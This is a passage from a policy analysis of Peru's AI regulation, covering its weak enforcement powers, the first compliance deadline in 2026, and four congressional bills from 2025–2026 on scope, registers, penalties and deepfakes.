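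Poor data is a good reason for a ministry to postpone an AI project, but not to drop the safeguards. A ministry that builds or uses no AI has few duties. If it goes ahead with faulty records, the system may repeat their errors and biases. To prevent this, the regulation makes the data governance officer responsible for promoting data quality, but hardly any ministry had such an officer when the regulation came out. León Pacheco also doubts that reporting public bodies to the Comptroller General will achieve much if they lack the skills and money to comply.

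### Persuasion first, penalties last

Paredes Medina (2025), in *La regulación de la inteligencia artificial dentro del marco del derecho digital*, argues that a state with few resources should not try to police every system. He applies "responsive regulation", Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite's theory that regulators should begin with persuasion and impose increasingly severe penalties only if it fails. The Secretariat would start with guides and technical help. If it found a high-risk system without human oversight, it would give the firm time to correct the fault and close the case if the firm did so. Firms that refused would face fines, and the worst offenders could lose the right to operate AI systems. This would spare the state long proceedings and the cost of hiring scarce specialists to inspect every firm.

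Paredes Medina recognises that the Secretariat controls only the bottom of this pyramid. If Indecopi or the data protection authority is overloaded, lacks expertise or has other priorities, the threat of a penalty weakens. Citing Peru's environmental enforcement agency, he warns that firms can mistake leniency for impunity. He therefore wants binding protocols requiring the other authorities to prioritise the Secretariat's cases, and rewards for whistleblowers.

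This is a sensible way to use a small staff, but it also supports the critics' complaint about weak powers. In the theory, persuasion works because the regulator can credibly threaten a penalty. Protocols could speed up cases that already involve a breach of data protection or consumer law, but only a law could create a penalty for breaching the AI regulation alone.

### The first deadline

The first group of public bodies and firms had to comply by 10 September 2026. *Tablero digital 2026* (Montezuma, 2026), a column in the business daily *Gestión*, reminded firms in the affected sectors that the deadline was approaching. A few days earlier, another *Gestión* column, *Las empresas en Perú frente a la IA* (Morales Cáceres, 2026), had said that the new duties would require more work from data protection officers. For private firms this is more advice than obligation, because under article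 9 they only have to take the officer's role as a reference.

The deadline did not require anyone to register a system or send the Secretariat proof of compliance, so it produced no count of who had complied. Some preparation is visible in the public sector, where each body must approve an AI policy. The state pensions office, ONP, approved one in 2026 that covers all its staff and includes a system for managing AI, according to Uniandes. The Secretariat must report on progress to Congress's science committee by the end of March each year, so its report on 2026 is due in March 2027.

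Organisations had little official guidance to work from. The government published the national AI strategy on 1 May 2026, according to state news agency Andina's *Peru* (2026). The strategy applies to all public bodies, and firms may use it as a reference. But the ethical guidelines were already overdue in August. Gobierno del Perú's *Estándares Éticos de la IA para el Gobierno Digital de Perú* (2024) offers some help with principles such as human dignity, fairness and transparency. However, it predates the regulation by nine months and concerns digital government, so it cannot replace guidelines that must also cover private firms.

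The regulation sets no date for the guidelines on transparency or the detailed rules on impact assessments. It is unclear whether the Secretariat had issued either of these, or the ethical guidelines, by December 2026. Delay is hardest on public bodies because, unlike firms, they must carry out the impact assessment. Until the detailed rules exist, a ministry has to postpone a high-risk system or devise its own method without knowing whether the Secretariat will accept it.

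## Bills to amend the law or add new AI rules (2025–2026)

A decree cannot create fines, so critics who want penalties for breaking the AI rules need Congress to pass them. Between November 2025 and May 2026, four members of Congress introduced bills to amend the 2023 law. Each bill also ordered the government to revise the law's implementing regulation, which was only months old. None appears to have reached a vote. Congress moved faster on criminal law, where it had already made the use of AI a reason for harsher sentences.

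### Three adjectives in article 4

Bill 13553/2025-CR drew the most official comment, although it proposes the smallest change. Jhakeline Ugarte Mamani filed the bill, *Ley que modifica el artículo 4 de la Ley 31814*, on 12 December 2025 for the left-wing group Juntos por el Perú – Voces del Pueblo – Bloque Magisterial. It would reword one line of Article 4 of the 2023 law, which directs the Secretariat to promote an AI "ecosystem of collaboration". The new wording would call for a "progressive, rights-protecting and collaborative" ecosystem, and the government would have 60 days to amend the regulation to match.

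Ugarte Mamani argued that AI projects in Peru run in isolation, with no common platform to ensure minimum standards of ethics and security, and that weak state coordination limits investment. Mejía made a similar complaint about disconnected spending and duplicated work. But the bill does not create a platform or require anyone to share anything. The word "progressive" would not make the regulation more gradual, because its duties already phase in until 2029.

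The bill went to the Committee on Decentralisation and then the Committee on Science. The Congreso de la República's *Informe de admisibilidad N°016-CCIT-2025-2026*, from January 2026, lists seven organisations to consult, including Hiperderecho and the Lima Chamber of Commerce. The official replies conflicted.

The Prime Minister's office opposed the bill. In *Opinión sobre el Proyecto de Ley N° 13553/2025-CR*, Falconi Galvez (2026) sent the Science Committee a report in which the office's lawyers, relying mainly on the Secretariat's analysis, found the bill "not viable". The Secretariat called the change "merely declarative" because it added no definition, duty or legal consequence. It also said Ugarte Mamani had identified no gap in the existing rules and that repeating ideas already in the law could create legal uncertainty.

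The Justice Ministry was less critical of the bill. In *Informe legal N.° 082-2026-JUS/DGDNCR*, Borda Gonzales (2026) considered it constitutional because Congress may amend its own laws and the state has a constitutional duty to promote technology. But he found that the bill's statement of reasons failed three drafting requirements because it did not analyse the current situation, assess any effects beyond public spending or examine whether the change was lawful. He left the assessment of the bill's technical merits to the Secretariat.

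CONCYTEC, the national science council, supported the bill. In *Opinión del Proyecto de Ley N° 13553-2025-CR*, its president, Sánchez Calderón (2026), passed on reports from technical staff who thought the new wording would help them check ethical safeguards when they evaluate science policy. CONCYTEC's lawyers were less enthusiastic. They thought "rights-protecting" was redundant and "collaborative" was already covered, but accepted "progressive" because it might allow more flexibility. The Prime Minister's lawyers cited an earlier CONCYTEC report on the redundancy, although that report had found the bill viable with a reservation. *Solicitud de opinión del Proyecto de Ley N° 13553/2025-CR* (Gavilano Iglesias, 2026) reports that the Education Ministry's educational technology office found the bill consistent with its own guidelines on digital learning.

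The Secretariat has the better argument, because CONCYTEC's staff can check ethical safeguards without the adjective proposed for article 4. But the 2023 law would have had trouble passing the Secretariat's test. Hiperderecho made nearly the same objection to the original bill, and scholars still call the resulting law declarative.

### A scope clause for private firms

On 11 November 2025, Elizabeth Medina Hermosilla filed *Ley que modifica la Ley N° 31814* for the party Somos Perú, a bill that addresses whom the 2023 law covers. A new article 6 would apply the law to private companies that develop, supply, integrate or deploy AI if they are based in Peru or offer products or services there. Article 7 would create a national register of high-risk systems, and suppliers would have to register before putting such a system on the market. The bill would also add four principles, including a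 ban on discriminatory practices and a right to due process for people affected by automated decisions. The government would have 120 days to adapt the regulation.

Medina Hermosilla wrongly argued that the regulation covers state-owned companies but leaves out private developers and implementers. The regulation has a chapter of duties for private firms and a timetable for applying them. She was right, however, that the law itself does not define its scope. Her clause would therefore address a different criticism from hers, that the private duties have no basis in the law, because a company could no longer say that Congress never meant to include it. The clause would give less support to the bans, because discrimination is the only practice the bill itself prohibits.

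The register would work less well. Read literally, the bill would not require a bank to register a credit-scoring model it builds for its own use, or a ministry to register software it writes itself, because neither puts the system on the market. The bill sets no penalty for failing to register. Its liability principle covers only harm to "the consumer", which may leave out a job applicant whom an algorithm rejects. The bill would also weaken the existing rules by excluding national defence and security without conditions, whereas the regulation exempts such systems only if they respect principles such as proportionality.

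She defended the bill partly on economic grounds, arguing that clear rules would attract foreign investment and help Peru join the OECD. She blamed the lack of such rules for Peru's ranking of 63rd out of 193 in an AI readiness index by the consultancy Oxford Insights. The ranking is weak evidence for her argument because Chile, which had postponed binding rules, came 38th in the same index.

### Penalties under other authorities' rules

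The most ambitious bill, *Ley que complementa y fortalece el marco de gobernanza*, came from David Jiménez Heredia of the right-wing party Fuerza Popular. The text is dated February 2026, but six colleagues signed it only at the end of April, and the last signature is from 6 May. The bill has ten articles of its own and would also add a transparency principle and an article on enforcement to the 2023 law.

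| Subject | The regulation | Jiménez Heredia's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Human review | No explicit right to demand it | A right to an explanation and to review by a competent person |
| Impact assessment of high-risk systems | Voluntary for firms | Mandatory for everyone, with periodic reviews |
| Audits of high-risk systems | A duty of public bodies | Internal and external audits in both sectors |
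| Public register | None | A register of high-risk systems, with exceptions for trade secrets, national security and personal data |
| Penalties | None of its own | Breaches punishable under the rules of each sector |

This addresses several criticisms, including Access Now and Hiperderecho's calls for equal duties on firms and a detailed public list of the state's AI systems. The right to human review would help loan applicants rejected by a bank's scoring system.

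The article on penalties is the most important and the least certain to work. It would make breaches of the law and the regulation punishable under "the applicable sectoral administrative regimes". Jiménez Heredia explained that this avoids creating a new system of penalties and leaves existing authorities in charge. But Peru's administrative procedure law allows an authority to punish only infractions that a law, or a regulation authorised by a law, expressly describes. Neither the consumer code nor the data protection law describes failing to keep a record of how an AI system works as an infraction. If Indecopi, the consumer agency, tried to fine a bank for this, the bank could argue that the new article specifies neither the infraction nor the amount of the fine. Congress could fix this by listing infractions and fines in the bill, or by authorising each sector's regulator to write them.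 The article would also make breaches of "principles" punishable, although a principle such as ethical development is too vague to support a fine.

The bill's rule on compensation looks more useful. A developer, supplier or operator would be liable for harm if it skipped the impact assessment, neglected human oversight or failed to document the system. An injured person could point to a specific failure, and in cases involving high-risk systems, a judge could consider that the company knows much more about the system than the victim does.

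Businesses would have good reason to object to the timing. The bill has no timetable of its own and no exception for small firms, and Peruvian laws normally take effect the day after publication. A mining company that has until 2028 to comply with the regulation could face mandatory assessments and audits much sooner.

None of the four bills provides new money because, as Sánchez Calderón's lawyers pointed out, article 79 of the constitution bars members of Congress from proposing new public spending. Members can give the Secretariat more work, but they need the executive's agreement to fund it. Jiménez Heredia's bill, for example, would have the Secretariat run a national register out of its existing budget. Bills from members of Congress therefore can't solve the funding problem, and those that create registers would make it worse.

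### Deepfakes and the criminal code

Edgard Reymundo Mercado filed the earliest of the four bills, *Ley que modifica la Ley N° 31814*, on 7 November 2025 for the Bloque Democrático Popular. He was worried about deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio), cloned voices and false news at elections, and he cited EU and Chinese rules that require labels on AI-generated content. His bill adds a principle of "traceability", worded as a statement that one can trace the origin of AI-generated data, and inserts the word "traceable" into two lines of article 4. It does not require labels or impose any other duty on fraudsters or the companies whose software they use.

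Jiménez Heredia's bill addresses the same problem more strictly. It would require people to identify synthetic content that could mislead others about its origin, and would prohibit such content when its purpose is impersonation, fraud or harm to fundamental rights.

Congress has also used criminal law. Law 32314 of April 2025 makes the use of AI an aggravating factor in several crimes, which allows heavier sentences. Bill 14760/2025-CR, on synthetic media, would go further, with prison terms of up to ten years. Heavier sentences may suit a swindler who clones the voice of a victim's relative, since AI makes such deception easy and convincing. But they apply only after a crime has been committed, and investigators must first find the offender and show that they used AI. Labels and traceable files could help investigators do this, so Reymundo Mercado's aim is sensible, even though his text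 would not achieve it.

Paredes Medina sees a conflict between an executive that promotes AI and a Congress that punishes its use. The criminal measures fit this description, but the rest of the record is more mixed. Congress wrote the law that promotes AI, and the executive wrote the bans in article 23. Of the four bills on the 2023 law, only Jiménez Heredia's mentions penalties, and it leaves criminal liability to the existing rules. Promotion and punishment also need not conflict, because the government can encourage lawful uses of AI while punishing fraud. The more serious problem is that Peru has longer sentences for fraud with AI but no fines for breaking the AI regulation.

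### Too many bills, too quickly?

Mejía calls the rush to legislate *apremio regulatorio*, or regulatory haste. The number of bills supports his view. One count in 2025 found 25 pending bills on AI, and by July 2026 there were nearly fifty. The Universidad de los Andes database has 73 entries for Peru, but these cover all kinds of instruments, including guidelines and internal policies. The two bill counts differ partly because members kept filing new bills, and both depend on what counts as an AI bill. Jiménez Heredia's list of similar proposals includes one on AI in road transport and another that would oblige public bodies to use AI, which Ugarte Mamani had filed in January 2024. All four bills on the list dated from 2023 or 2024 and were still in committee. Jiménez Heredia left out the three bills from late 2025 that would amend the same law as his own.

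The bills also seem hastily drafted. Reymundo Mercado's is presented as changing article 3 but amends article 4. Medina Hermosilla's has two articles numbered 3, and its text contains neither the incentives for small firms nor the "sandbox" for supervised testing that she lists among its benefits. Jiménez Heredia's analysis lists the same costs for companies as for the state, word for word, including the cost of running the register. Several links in his footnotes have a tag showing they came from ChatGPT.

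The sponsors can reply that the harm is already happening. Reymundo Mercado pointed to complaints of cloned voices and fake video calls, and Jiménez Heredia argued that people need enforceable rights when opaque systems make important decisions about them. Still, all four sponsors wrote before the regulation's first compliance deadline in September 2026, so they could not know how its duties worked in practice. That was a good reason to wait before adding registers and audits, but a weaker reason to postpone penalties, because anyone reading the regulation could see it had none.

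### A new Congress

In July 2026 a two-chamber Congress replaced the single chamber that had received these bills. When previous Congresses ended, pending bills lapsed unless a parliamentary group asked to revive them. It is unclear whether anyone has revived the four bills or bill 14760. The last known step on bill 13553 is the Education Ministry's opinion of 24 March 2026.

A bill from October 2026 deals with AI in schools. Jiménez Heredia's earlier *Proyecto de ley que incorpora la enseñanza de tecnologías de inteligencia artificial* proposed teaching AI at every level of education. New bills now have to pass the Chamber of Deputies and then the Senate, which may reduce the haste that Mejía criticised.

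The executive may have a quicker way to add AI rules than a bill in Congress. In 2026 the government asked Congress for legislative powers, which would let it issue decrees with the rank of law on the subjects that Congress specifies. It is unclear whether the request covers AI. If it does, the government could create infractions and fines itself, and article 79 would not stop it from proposing money for the Secretariat to enforce them.
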